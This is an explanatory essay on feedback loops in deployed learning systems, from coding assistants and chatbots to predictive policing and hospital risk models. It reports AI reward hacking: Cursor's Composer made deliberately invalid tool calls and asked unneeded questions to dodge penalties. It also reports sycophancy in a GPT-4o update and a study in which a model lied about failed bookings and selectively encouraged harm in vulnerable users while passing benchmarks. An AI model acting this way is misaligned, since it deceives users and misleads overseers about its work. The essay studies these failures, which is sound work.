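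In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) call what happens in the last two "auto-induced distributional shift", meaning a change in the mix of cases a system receives that is caused by the system's own behaviour. The system may change who uses it, as in the sampling loop described earlier, or what those users want, as in the individual loop. Krueger and colleagues stress that such shifts are not bad in themselves. A collision alarm also changes its own inputs, because drivers brake and the predicted crashes don't happen. In the news app, the shift is unwanted because the makers wanted the app to serve readers' existing interests.

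### Cursor's autocomplete

The code editor Cursor is a useful case because its developers have published how they turn reactions into rewards, including some of what went wrong. SpaceX has since bought the company, as Cursor announced, and the product is now called Grok Build (Bonifacic, 2026, *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified*).

Cursor's Tab model predicts what a programmer will do next and, if it is confident enough, shows a suggestion that the programmer can accept by pressing the Tab key. It runs whenever someone types a character or moves the cursor, which amounted to over 400 million requests a day when Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, described its training. In their simplified example, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is *p*, showing the suggestion earns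 on average

0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25

The model therefore gets the most reward by showing suggestions with at least a 25% chance of acceptance and otherwise showing nothing. The actual reward also depends on a suggestion's size and on jumps to other places in the code.

The training method only works with reactions to the current model. After each update, the existing data are reactions to the previous model's suggestions, so Cursor has to release the new version before it can calculate the next update. Releasing a version and collecting the data took 1.5 to 2 hours.

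The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If programmers used the editor as often as before, they accepted about the same number of suggestions (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01). Most of the improvement came from showing fewer unwanted suggestions, which helps because wrong suggestions interrupt people's work.

But acceptance can also rise without any improvement in the code. Suppose programmers accept a type of suggestion 20% of the time. The average reward for showing it is −0.05, so the model learns not to show it. If programmers become less careful and accept it 30% of the time, the average reward rises to +0.05, and the model learns to show it. Cursor's figures don't distinguish this effect from an improvement in the suggestions. Doing so would require checking whether the accepted code was correct.

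### Retraining an agent every five hours

Cursor later applied the same approach to Composer, an agent that edits files and runs commands at a programmer's request. By 2026 it was releasing new versions of Composer as often as every five hours. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, describe the cycle:

1. The editor records how users respond to the current version, and Cursor converts billions of tokens (fragments of text) from these interactions into reward signals.
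2. Cursor calculates how to adjust the model's weights and updates them.
3. The updated model goes through a set of tests, including the company's own CursorBench, to check that it hasn't become significantly worse at anything they measure.
4. If the results are good, Cursor releases the new version, and users' reactions to it start the next cycle.

Companies usually train coding agents in simulated environments, where a program can check the result. Jackson and colleagues argue that the user is much harder to simulate than the computer, and that training on live use makes simulating the user unnecessary. In a live comparison for Composer 1.5, the agent's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups, and the delay before a response fell by 10.3%.

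Composer also found two ways to raise its reward without doing better work, which researchers call reward hacking. The first involved tool calls, the requests an agent makes to read a file or run a command. Cursor was discarding any interaction with an invalid call, so failures in those interactions never counted against Composer. Composer learned to make invalid calls on purpose when it was likely to fail at a task. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as bad examples.

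The second involved clarifying questions. Part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, so it received no penalty for code it didn't write, and it learned to ask a question instead of attempting a risky edit. Some questions are useful, but nothing in the reward limited them, and the rate of editing would have collapsed if Cursor's engineers hadn't noticed the decline while monitoring the model and changed the reward function.

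Both tricks let the model avoid a negative expected score, as Tab does by showing no suggestion. Suppose a good edit scores 1, a bad edit scores −1, and a question scores 0. If the model has a 40% chance of getting the edit right, trying scores −0.2 on average, so asking is better. The zero-score option was deliberate in Tab, where it was meant to keep bad suggestions off the screen, but accidental in Composer.

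Jackson and colleagues accept that live training makes reward hacking more likely, but think it also makes hacks harder to get away with. In a simulation, a model that cheats gets a higher score, whereas real users who are trying to finish something will object. Jackson and colleagues therefore treat each hack as a bug report. This describes both cases fairly, since a programmer soon notices that the agent isn't writing any code. It is less reassuring about faults that users like or have stopped noticing, because users don't complain about those.

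### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI released a model with this kind of fault in April 2025, when an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, made it much more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered people and also validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time.

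OpenAI had already been rewarding the model for correct, helpful and safe answers, among other things. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, changes to memory, and newer training data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. The company thinks the ratings probably made sycophancy worse, because users sometimes prefer agreeable answers.

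OpenAI's checks before release failed for several reasons. The model mostly did well on offline evaluations, which score its answers to prepared prompts, but none of the evaluations used to approve releases measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, which gave a small share of users the new version and compared their reactions with everyone else's. Those users liked it, and OpenAI released the update despite the testers' doubts.

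The A/B test was a weak check because it partly measured what the model had been trained to do. OpenAI had trained the model to earn thumbs-up ratings, and its A/B tests normally include those ratings, along with side-by-side preferences and how much people use the model. Only the testers' evidence didn't depend on whether users were pleased, and it was a vague impression that had to be weighed against the test's numbers.

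OpenAI reversed the update less than a week after starting to release it. The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday it was clear there was a problem, and late that night the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation, to reduce the harm quickly. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI then added tests for sycophancy and said it would block future releases over behaviour problems even when the A/B results were good.

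OpenAI said in an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. This explanation is plausible, but OpenAI called its fuller account an early assessment and has not published a comparison with an otherwise identical model trained without the ratings. The model was also in use for only a few days, so the episode can't show what would have happened if OpenAI had trained the next version on the reactions of people who had got used to this one.

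### What people reward

A live experiment at Meta isolates the effect of training on approval more clearly. Users of the Meta AI chatbot can add a heart to a reply, and do so for about one reply in a thousand. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model on a million replies to predict which ones would get a heart. They then trained three versions of a chatbot with the same fixed rewards for helpfulness and safety, varying only the weight given to predicted hearts. Each version answered at least a million prompts from real users.

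| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts received | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The training increased hearts by 28%, but hearts were so rare that this meant only 28 more per 100,000 replies. The gains were largest in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. The chatbot became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks. Its helpfulness, as scored by a model trained on expert judgements, fell as the training gave more weight to hearts.

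The chatbot also started saying goodbye too early. People often give a heart as they end a conversation, so in the training data a reply containing "bye" was twice as likely as the average reply to have one. The model learned to say goodbye, and the version that gave hearts the most weight sometimes said "bye" turn after turn to a user who was still typing. Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the version that wasn't.

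Han and colleagues chose hearts partly because users who gave more of them on their first day were more likely to be active in the second week, which they take as a sign of long-term satisfaction. But people may also come back because they have become dependent. Participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments were more willing to return to the chatbot that flattered them. The Meta test counted reactions and did not measure how the replies affected people's beliefs or decisions.

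Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, studied which harms show up in users' ratings. They used an AI classifier to search more than 500,000 rated interactions with Claude, the chatbot made by Anthropic, where two of the four researchers worked. The classifier looked for conversations that could leave users with false beliefs, or in which users left moral judgements or personal decisions to the chatbot. Conversations with a moderate or severe risk of this kind received a thumbs-up more often than average.

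Once the harm had happened, ratings differed by the type of harm. If users appeared to have adopted a false belief, approval was still above average. If they had acted on the chatbot's advice against their own values, for instance by sending a message it had drafted and then regretting it, approval was well below average. Users who believe a falsehood, unlike those who regret a message, don't know that something went wrong. A thumbs-down can therefore teach a model to avoid giving advice that users regret following, but probably not to avoid encouraging false beliefs.

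Severe risks were rare in a separate sample of 1.5 million ordinary conversations, where the most common, a distorted view of reality, appeared in fewer than one in a thousand. The ratings can't show how the same users would have judged a different reply.

Training on preferences doesn't have to make this problem worse. Sharma and colleagues used a standard reward model, trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, to pick the best of up to 32 replies to each of 360 invented prompts that invited bad advice. Selecting more strictly by its scores made little difference to how often the chosen reply was disempowering. So this reward model didn't favour disempowering replies, as users' raw ratings appear to, but it didn't counteract that preference either.

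### Harm to a small group

Training on approval can also produce a model that treats most people well and a few people badly. Williams, Carroll and colleagues showed this in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), using small language models of the time, mainly Meta's Llama 3 8B. Other language models simulated the users and rated the replies. Training made well-rated replies more likely and badly rated ones less likely, and the updated model then held the next round of conversations.

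At first, every simulated user could be won over by harmful replies. The model had already been through safety training, but within a few rounds it was encouraging users who wanted to take drugs or commit violence, and agreeing with extreme political views. When a booking tool failed, the model told users that the booking had gone through, because they couldn't see the error and rated the false confirmation highly.

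The researchers then made the therapy conversations more realistic by having only 2% of users reward harmful encouragement. Background descriptions implied that these users were gullible or overdependent on the chatbot and that the other 98% made their own decisions. The model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in the 2% and to give everyone else appropriate advice. It did the same when the descriptions gave cues that didn't mention gullibility. Nobody had told it to look for vulnerable people, but treating the two groups differently earned a higher reward.

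Average ratings would barely show such a change. Suppose 98% of users approve of 70% of replies both before and after training, while approval among the other 2% rises from 20% to 90% because the model now encourages their worst ideas. Overall approval rises from 69% to 70.4%, which the developer sees as a slight improvement. Standard tests may also miss the change. On benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity, the model that targeted the 2% scored the same as before training, presumably because the test questions lacked the cues that triggered the bad behaviour.

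Williams and colleagues also tried two remedies. Adding safety examples did little to reduce the harmful replies in the therapy conversations, even when those examples made up three quarters of the training data. It did improve the benchmark scores, so the model looked safer than it was. Having another model remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better in some settings, but in the booking task the chatbot stopped lying about bookings and began to talk people out of making them, for example by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in such weather.

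These experiments show that targeting can emerge from ordinary training on ratings, but not how often. The researchers decided how the susceptible users would react, and they acknowledge that one of their other settings was unrealistic. Larger models from another family, with up to 27 billion parameters, also became harmful, though all the models tested are far weaker than those of 2026. The later Meta test had real users, but Han and colleagues broke down the results by type of conversation, not by users' susceptibility, so it doesn't show whether targeting occurred. Repeating the experiment on real people would mean letting a model harm some of them.

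### Why problems appear late

Offline tests miss these effects because they don't involve a person whom the model could influence. The prompts stay the same whatever the model answers, so a test can detect flattery but not whether it has made someone more confident or more willing to accept the next suggestion. The research on chatbot conversations suggests that these changes in a person may take many turns.

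A trial with real users includes their reactions, but it may end before the harm appears. Frequent updates also make the cause of the harm hard to find. If a harm takes a month to become visible, a model updated every five hours could have changed 144 times by then.

Developers may also fail to foresee a shift because the incentive for it depends on details of the training method. Krueger and colleagues tested this with a simple game in which a program chooses each round whether to invest. If it invests, it loses half a point now and gains one point in the next round. The researchers wanted a program that considers only the current round, because such a program has no reason to change its surroundings for later gain. It should never invest.

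A standard learning method passed this test almost every time. Krueger and colleagues then added an outer layer that trained many copies of the program in parallel and regularly replaced the worst-scoring fifth with copies of the best. With this layer, the programs often invested, even though the reward for each round was unchanged, because those that happened to invest had collected more points when the outer layer compared them. One method without an outer layer also failed in three out of five runs, so a short-sighted reward doesn't guarantee short-sighted behaviour.

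A similar effect appeared in a simulated news recommender. The simulation was built so that showing an article raised users' interest in its topic, and users who disliked what they saw came back less. Adding the outer layer made the recommender more accurate, but it also made users' interests and the mix of users change faster. Regularly swapping the programs between environments, so that none benefited from its own investments, largely solved the problem in the simple game but not in the recommender.

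Something similar could happen at a company without anyone choosing it. Tab's training considers the reward for one suggestion at a time, so training alone doesn't reward the model for making programmers easier to please next month. But if a company runs several versions for weeks, each with its own users, and keeps the one with the highest acceptance rate, its managers act as the outer layer. A version that had made its users less critical would have an advantage. Nobody has shown that this has happened, and the published measures would not reveal it.

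### The case for continual learning

A company could avoid many of these problems by freezing its model, but a frozen model's performance can drop over time. Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026) argue in *Position* that many deployed systems should never stop learning. They object to the usual practice of training a model, freezing it, and retraining it when its performance has dropped too far. Continual learning, in which a deployed model keeps updating on data from its own use, would avoid the loss of performance between retrainings.

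Their argument applies to systems that still receive a usable reward after release and work in a world too complex to master in advance. A program that has completely solved draughts can stop learning. A coding assistant can't, for four reasons:

- The system's own actions change its surroundings, as when a recommender alters what its users like.
- The surroundings also change for other reasons, such as new software libraries or the time of year.
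- The people in charge may change the goal, for example after a new law.
- Situations come up that never appeared in training.

Besides Tab, Behdin and colleagues' main commercial example is the ride-hailing company Lyft, which in 2021 began using an algorithm that learns from each match between a driver and a passenger. Every match moves a driver and so changes which matches are possible next. The researchers cite Lyft's report that the algorithm let drivers complete millions of additional rides a year, increased annual revenue by over $30 million, and improved pickup times. Before releasing the new algorithm everywhere, Lyft repeatedly switched between it and the old one to compare their effects.

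Frequent updates can also help correct errors. As calculated earlier, a correction based on old measurements has to be gentler to avoid overshooting, so a developer who can measure and respond within hours can safely correct more strongly. This only helps with errors that show up in the reward within hours.

Developers can test a fixed model thoroughly before release, whereas one that keeps learning may become unsafe later. Behdin and colleagues argue that a fixed model also becomes unsafe as the world changes around it, unless people step in, which carries its own risks. They recommend constant monitoring and a fallback version in case the learning model misbehaves. They would also like the system to decide for itself when and how to update, but experience so far is less encouraging. Cursor's engineers had to repair Composer's reward by hand twice, and at OpenAI the only warning before release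 came from human testers.

The disagreement is mostly about which rewards to trust. Behdin and colleagues limit their claim to signals that a developer can trust, in which they include click-through rates, revenue and acceptance of suggestions. These signals reliably record what people did, but not whether people were better off, and the gap between the two widens when the system can change people's minds. A chatbot can persuade someone that its advice was good, whereas Lyft's algorithm can't easily convince a passenger that a car has arrived when it hasn't. Behdin and colleagues cite the recommender that alters its users' tastes as a reason for the system to keep learning, while Krueger and colleagues treat much the same case as a reason to be careful about what the system learns from.

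One alternative is to learn from people's corrections instead of their approval. *Echo* (Dong, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes a code completion system at Tencent Cloud that does this. The system waits until the programmer has moved on to another part of the code, then records the code that is now where the model made its suggestion. This finished code is more informative than a rejection because it shows what the programmer wanted instead. A second model trims it to the length of a single suggestion, and the first model learns to produce the trimmed version. The acceptance rate rose from 25.7% to 35.7%.

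The method relies on programmers to fix the model's errors, because they are responsible for the result. When they do, the loop can correct the model, but any faulty line they accept becomes part of the finished code, and the next model learns it as the right answer, much as iNaturalist's model learned the wrong name for an insect.

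## How can acting on a prediction hide the evidence that it was wrong?

When people act on a prediction about crime or illness, they may lose the evidence that would have shown it was wrong, whereas a programmer who accepts a faulty line of code may still discover the fault later. Acting on the prediction can determine which outcomes are recorded, as when police look for crime only where it was forecast. It can also change the outcome, as when doctors treat a patient because a model predicted illness. In both cases, the developer retrains the model on records that its predictions have already influenced.

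### Crime recorded only where police look

Predictive policing software forecasts where crime will happen so that a department can decide where to patrol. PredPol, one of the best-known products, was based on the assumption that crimes behave a little like earthquakes, in that each one temporarily raises the expected rate of further crimes in the same area. Its forecasts used only recorded incidents, so unrecorded crimes had no effect on them.

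In *To predict and serve?*, Lum and Isaac (2016) ran PredPol's published algorithm on police records of drug incidents in Oakland, California. They chose drugs because health surveys estimate drug use without depending on the police. According to The Markup (2021), they found that the algorithm would have disproportionately targeted Black and Latino neighbourhoods. When the simulated patrols found extra crimes in the targeted places, the algorithm sent patrols back there more and more.

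Lum answered several objections in the Human Rights Data Analysis Group's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* (2016), including that PredPol didn't forecast drug crime and that people don't always take drugs at home, where the survey-based estimate placed them. She replied to the second that most drug use happens indoors and that about 65% of the recorded incidents were for possession rather than dealing. More importantly, the feedback loop doesn't depend on that estimate. Even if the records were representative at first, sending patrols according to the forecasts would make them unrepresentative.

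Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, explain why with an urn model. The urn holds a red ball for each recorded incident in area A and a black ball for each one in area B. Every day, someone draws a ball at random and puts it back, and an officer patrols the matching area. If the officer finds a crime, another ball of that colour goes into the urn.

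Suppose the two areas have equal crime and the urn starts with one ball of each colour. The first draw is red, and the officer finds a crime in A. Two of the three balls are now red, so the next patrol has a 67% chance of going to A. If it goes there and finds another crime, the chance rises to 75%. B's crimes go unrecorded because no officer is there to see them. The proportion of red balls eventually settles at a level set by chance, and from this start every level between 0 and 100% is equally likely.

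A longer history of recorded incidents makes the result less random but no more accurate. Oakland's two areas with the most recorded drug incidents had 609 and 379. If their true crime rates were equal, the urn would keep sending about 62% of patrols to the first area however long it ran. The multiplier is about 1, so the original error stays about the same size.

If one area does have slightly more crime, the difference grows. In a simplified version, 100 patrols go out each round and only the latest round's records count. Suppose a patrol finds a crime 10% of the time in A and 11% in B.

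| Round | Patrols to A | Patrols to B | Crimes recorded in A | Crimes recorded in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 5.0 | 5.5 |
| 2 | 47.6 | 52.4 | 4.8 | 5.8 |
| 3 | 45.2 | 54.8 | 4.5 | 6.0 |
| 10 | 29.8 | 70.2 | 3.0 | 7.7 |
| 25 | 9.2 | 90.8 | 0.9 | 10.0 |
| 50 | 0.9 | 99.1 | 0.1 | 10.9 |

The first round's records correctly show that B has 52.4% of the crime, so B gets 52.4% of the patrols in round 2. After that, the records reflect differences in both crime and patrols, so the ratio of B's patrols to A's grows by 10% every round.

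Ensign and colleagues prove that the full urn, which keeps all its balls, also sends every patrol to B in the very long run. If the urn starts with 100 balls of each colour, 10,000 patrols would on average raise B's share only to about 54%, because the old records slow the change. Larger differences between the areas and shorter memories speed it up. When Ensign and colleagues simulated Oakland's two busiest areas, they removed 1% of the balls each day to imitate PredPol's limited memory. Estimated drug use justified sending 57% of patrols to the busiest area, but over 1,000 simulated days the urn shifted to sending all of them there.

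#### Patrol records and residents' reports

The result changes a great deal if the records also include crimes that residents report. Residents can report crimes in areas with no patrol, so their reports act as an independent correction. When Ensign and colleagues gave reports and patrol discoveries equal weight, the urn model no longer drifted toward sending every patrol to one area. By their formula, the busiest area would get about 60% of patrols instead of the correct 57%. However, when they simulated PredPol's own algorithm, it still seemed prone to runaway feedback, even with many reports.

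This calculation assumes that residents report crime at its true rate, whether or not police are around. Ensign and colleagues acknowledge that reporting varies by area and by type of crime. If people in one neighbourhood rarely call the police, a system trained only on reports will underestimate crime there, though the error won't grow unless patrols also change how often people call. HRDAG notes that the Oakland data already included incidents that did not lead to an arrest, and that the data were very similar to what PredPol used. So switching from arrests to crime reports would not have answered the objection.

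These results all come from simulations. The main field evidence comes from *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?*, in which Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler analysed a randomised trial in Los Angeles. They found no significant difference in the racial make-up of arrests between patrols that followed the algorithm and control patrols. Two of the three researchers had helped to develop PredPol's method. The trial is good evidence that, in the short run, the software didn't make arrests more racially skewed than existing practice did, but it doesn't show whether the records drifted away from actual crime over years of use.

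Information on how widely police use such software is old. In a 2014 survey cited by Motherboard, 38% of police representatives said their departments already used it, and 70% expected to adopt it within two to five years. Motherboard also reported that Oakland's police had turned the software down and that some nearby departments had cancelled their contracts. The Markup reported in 2021 that there had been few independent studies because the companies had not released their raw data. It is unclear how many departments use the software now, or how much of its data comes from patrols it directed.

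Lenders similarly find out when they have underestimated a group's risk of default, because they make the loans and lose money. When they overestimate the risk, they refuse the loans and never see the repayments that would have proved them wrong.

### Forecasts that come true because doctors act on them

Hospitals usually know what happened to all their patients, including those a model rated as low risk, but treatment affects those outcomes. If doctors withhold treatment because a model predicts a bad outcome, they can cause that outcome and make the model look accurate.

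van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, give the example of radiotherapy for patients with end-stage cancer. A hospital wants to spare some patients the side effects, so it reserves the treatment for those whom a model expects to live longest. Fast-growing tumours shorten life, so the model gives those patients a worse forecast and they lose the treatment. But fast-growing tumours also respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital is withholding it from the patients it would help most.

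The harm can improve the model's score, as in the following example with invented numbers. The usual score is the AUC, which here is the probability that the model ranks a random survivor above a random patient who died, with ties counting as half. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1.

Suppose 100 patients have slow-growing tumours and 100 have fast-growing ones. When everyone gets radiotherapy, 70% of those with slow-growing tumours and 50% of those with fast-growing ones survive at least six months. The model learns these rates and has an AUC of 0.60. The hospital then stops treating fast-growing tumours, and survival among those patients drops to 30%, while survival in the other group stays at 70%. Twenty more people die within six months, but the AUC rises to 0.70 because the model now separates survivors from non-survivors more clearly.

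A hospital could notice the harm by checking the model's calibration, meaning whether outcomes happen as often as it predicts. The model predicted that 50% of patients with fast-growing tumours would survive, but only 30% did. Retraining would remove this warning sign, because the new model would predict 30%, the hospital would keep withholding treatment, and 30% would survive. The new model would be well calibrated but still harmful, and it would be performatively stable in the sense of Perdomo and colleagues.

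van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that if a model is calibrated before its release and stays calibrated afterwards without retraining, it has made no difference to patients. Either treatment decisions stayed the same, or they changed only where the treatment has no effect. They also work out what a change in the AUC means in a simple setting, where the hospital previously treated either everyone or no one and the model divides patients into two groups.

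| Treatment before the model | Who gets treatment with the model | If the AUC rises | If the AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | Patients with a good forecast | Harm | Benefit |
| No one | Patients with a good forecast | Benefit | Harm |
| Everyone | Patients with a bad forecast | Benefit | Harm |
| No one | Patients with a bad forecast | Harm | Benefit |

The same rise in accuracy can therefore occur whether patients are doing better or worse. In simulations by van Amsterdam and colleagues, the AUC could increase by more than 0.1 while patients came to harm, even without extreme treatment effects. Hospitals rarely treat everyone or no one, so the table is more useful for warning that a rise in accuracy can hide harm than for testing whether it does in a particular case.

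The radiotherapy case is hypothetical, but doctors sometimes use forecasts this way. The Manchester score for small-cell lung cancer, for example, is meant to spare patients with a poor outlook from treatment that doctors expect to be futile. Giving these patients less treatment may often be right, but doctors can't confirm that from the records alone, because the records don't show how the patients would have done with more.

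*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical case that gets worse with retraining. ECMO, which uses a machine to add oxygen to the blood outside the body, is expensive and risky, so the hospital offers it only to patients with at least a 10% chance of survival. A model predicts a 9% chance for patients with severe lung failure who have had a stem-cell transplant. They don't get ECMO, they die, and the retrained model predicts 0%. If ECMO later improves enough to save some of these patients, the hospital has no way to find out.

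Doctors' own judgements can be self-fulfilling in the same way. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* points out that once doctors decide treatment is futile and withdraw it, the patient's death seems to prove them right. If doctors disagree, some similar patients still get treatment, and their outcomes can reveal a mistake. But if every hospital follows the same model, few such patients may be treated.

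### Warnings that erase themselves

When doctors respond to a prediction that a patient will deteriorate by giving extra treatment, its success can make the model look wrong. Suppose a model flags 100 patients, 40 of whom would deteriorate without extra treatment. Doctors give all 100 extra treatment and prevent 30 from deteriorating, so the records show that only 10% deteriorated. After a developer retrains the model on these records, it predicts a 10% risk for similar patients. This is below the hospital's alert threshold of 20%, so the warnings stop. The next 100 such patients get no extra treatment, and 40 deteriorate.

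Retraining on those 100 patients brings the warnings back, and the cycle starts again. If each version is trained only on the latest group, the warnings alternate between on and off, and an average of 25 in every 100 patients deteriorate instead of 10. Keeping all the old records helps only a little, because the estimate then hovers around the 20% threshold. The warnings are off about a third of the time, and 20 in every 100 patients deteriorate.

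This is damping feedback that does harm. A high forecast leads to fewer bad outcomes, which lead to a lower forecast. Retraining brings the forecast closer to the recorded rate, as intended. But the recorded rate is the risk with treatment, and doctors deciding whom to treat need to know the risk without it.

Even if nobody retrains the model, a successful warning can look like a false alarm. Balcarcel and colleagues give the example of a model that warns of dangerously low blood pressure in patients with sepsis. If doctors respond with fluids and hydrocortisone and the patient's blood pressure stays at a safe level, the model appears to have overestimated the risk. The models that lead to the most effective treatment may therefore appear the least accurate.

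*Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* demonstrates this in a simulation with a published model that uses hospital records. The researchers gave some flagged patients a simulated treatment and, where it worked, changed a bad outcome to a good one. The model's measured accuracy dropped significantly as treatment became more common and more effective, even though the model hadn't changed. A hospital that tracked only measured accuracy might abandon a model that was saving lives.

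### What happens when developers retrain

Two research teams have simulated the retraining of hospital models. One looked at predictions that helped cause the outcomes they predicted, and the other looked mainly at warnings that led doctors to prevent the predicted outcome. Both teams used real patients' records, but they simulated how doctors reacted and how the outcomes changed.

*Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare* (Adam, Chang and colleagues, 2020) simulated doctors using a model that predicts patient deaths. It used records of about 31,000 intensive-care stays at a Boston hospital, in which about 10% of patients died. Whenever the model wrongly predicted that a survivor would die and the simulated doctor trusted it, the program changed the record to a death. The change represents a doctor switching from trying to cure the patient to palliative care. The researchers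 then updated the model with the altered records and repeated the process.

At first, the model wrongly predicted death for 20% of survivors. When doctors always trusted it, this false positive rate kept rising with further updates. The AUC stayed roughly flat because the model still ranked patients in much the same order, even as it predicted death for more of them. Another test compared a model trained only on the earliest two years of data with one updated every year. The updated model did better when its new records were clean, but worse when they included its own false alarms. Doctors who sometimes relied on their own judgement slowed the damage considerably.

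Adam and colleagues call this a worst-case analysis, and it is extreme. Out of 1,000 patients, 900 would survive. If the model wrongly predicts death for 20% of the 900 and every one of these predictions comes true, 180 more people die, and mortality rises from 10% to 28% in a single round. A hospital would surely notice that. If the model raised fewer false alarms, or doctors rarely acted on them, similar damage could build up much more slowly and be harder to catch.

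Vaid, Sawant and colleagues (2023), in *Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models*, used 130,000 intensive-care admissions in New York and Boston to simulate a mortality model whose warnings help doctors prevent deaths. They varied how often doctors acted on a warning and how often that helped. They set each version of the model to catch 90% of deaths, then measured its specificity, which is the share of survivors it correctly leaves unflagged. After one round of retraining, specificity had dropped by between 9% and 39%.

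An earlier version of the study, *Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools* (2022), describes a case at the upper end of this range. Only 5% of the correct warnings prevented a death, yet specificity fell from 0.44 to 0.27, meaning that the original model flagged 56% of survivors and the retrained one flagged 73%.

This effect is surprisingly large for so few prevented deaths, which may not be its only cause. The simulation also assumed that doctors neglected 1% of the patients whom the model had correctly rated as safe, and that these patients died. If mortality is 10%, this adds about four deaths per 1,000 patients, almost as many as the warnings prevent. Because these patients looked healthy, the retrained model may have to flag many more healthy-looking patients to keep catching 90% of deaths. The study's figures therefore probably combine the effects of successful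 treatment and neglect.

The choice of threshold determines whether retraining leads to missed warnings or to false alarms. In the earlier example, the threshold stayed at 20%, so the warnings stopped when the model's estimates fell below it. Vaid and colleagues also found that retrained models tended to underestimate risk. But they reset the threshold after every update to keep catching 90% of deaths, so the models raised more false alarms instead.

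Acting on one model's predictions can also distort the data another model relies on. Vaid and colleagues simulated the use of a model that predicts kidney injury, then trained a new mortality model on the resulting records. Its specificity was 8% to 15% lower, because preventing kidney injuries had also prevented some deaths. When both models ran at once, acting on one model's prediction could change a patient's condition and make the other's prediction out of date. This lowered the models' accuracy by 1% to 28%.

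### What hospitals have observed

Nobody seems to have published a field study that follows a hospital model through several rounds of retraining and measures how its influence changed the data. So the size of these effects in practice is unknown, though each step is plausible.

Most studies couldn't detect such a loop. *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows*, a review from January 2026, notes that many studies compare a hospital before and after it adopts a model. Other changes in care during that period can then look like effects of the model. Only a handful of randomised trials exist, and many AI early-warning systems have had no detectable effect on deaths. That finding helps show whether the systems work, but not what would happen if developers retrained them on the resulting records.

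Errors are harder to detect when performance checks are isolated and outcomes arrive late. *Validation is not enough*, from July 2026, reports that most studies check a model's performance at isolated moments, which can hide when it began to decline. Doctors often need days or weeks to confirm a diagnosis, and some outcomes take months. A developer may therefore retrain the model before anyone knows whether its earlier predictions were right.

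Hospitals would also need to record which predictions doctors acted on, as Vaid and colleagues recommend. Otherwise, when a flagged patient stays well, the developer can't tell whether the warning was false or the treatment worked.

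## Do people who consult the same AI come to think alike?

People who consult the same AI can come to think alike without speaking to each other, because the AI learns from and advises all of them. Experiments have found that people's writing becomes more alike when they write with an AI's help, but the evidence that their beliefs converge is much weaker. In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) offer a theory of how beliefs could converge. They call the end state lock-in, in which a population holds a belief so confidently that contrary evidence no longer shifts it.

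### Counting the same evidence again

Suppose 100 people want to know how late a certain bus usually runs. Each of them catches it once a day, and they all consult the same AI. Applied to this case, the model of Qiu and colleagues repeats these steps:

1. Each person adds the day's delay to their own records.
2. Each person combines those records with the AI's last answer to reach an overall estimate, which they hold with some degree of confidence.
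3. The AI learns everyone's overall estimates and combines them into a new answer.

The AI bases its answers partly on people's earlier estimates, and people base their estimates partly on the AI's earlier answers. Yet each treats the other's estimates as fresh evidence, so the same bus journeys are counted again and again, and everyone becomes more confident than the evidence justifies.

Whether everyone's estimate converges to the truth depends on the quantity (*N* − 1)λ₁λ₂. *N* − 1 is the number of people, since *N* counts all participants including the AI. λ₁ is the AI's trust in each person, and λ₂ is each person's trust in the AI. A trust of 1 means taking the other's confidence at face value, and a trust of 0.1 means counting it at a tenth. Qiu and colleagues prove that everyone's estimate converges to the truth if the quantity is 1 or less, and that the probability of this is zero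 if it is above 1. The loop multiplier for a single error also has a threshold of 1, but in this case confidence is what grows.

With 100 people and a trust of 0.1 on each side, *N* is 101 and the quantity is 100 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1. The AI weights each person's confidence by a tenth, so it gains as much confidence as ten people have together. Each person then weights the AI's confidence by a tenth and gets back as much as one person has, so all the old confidence returns and is added to the new evidence. This case is exactly at the threshold, so estimates still reach the truth, but any more trust on either side leads to lock-in.

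The table, calculated from the model's equations, shows how abrupt the change is. It gives each person's confidence after 100 days as the number of bus journeys that would justify that confidence.

| Trust on each side | (*N* − 1)λ₁λ₂ | Each person's confidence, in journeys |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (nobody uses the AI) | 0 | 100 |
| 0.09 | 0.81 | 524 |
| 0.10 | 1 | 2,800 |
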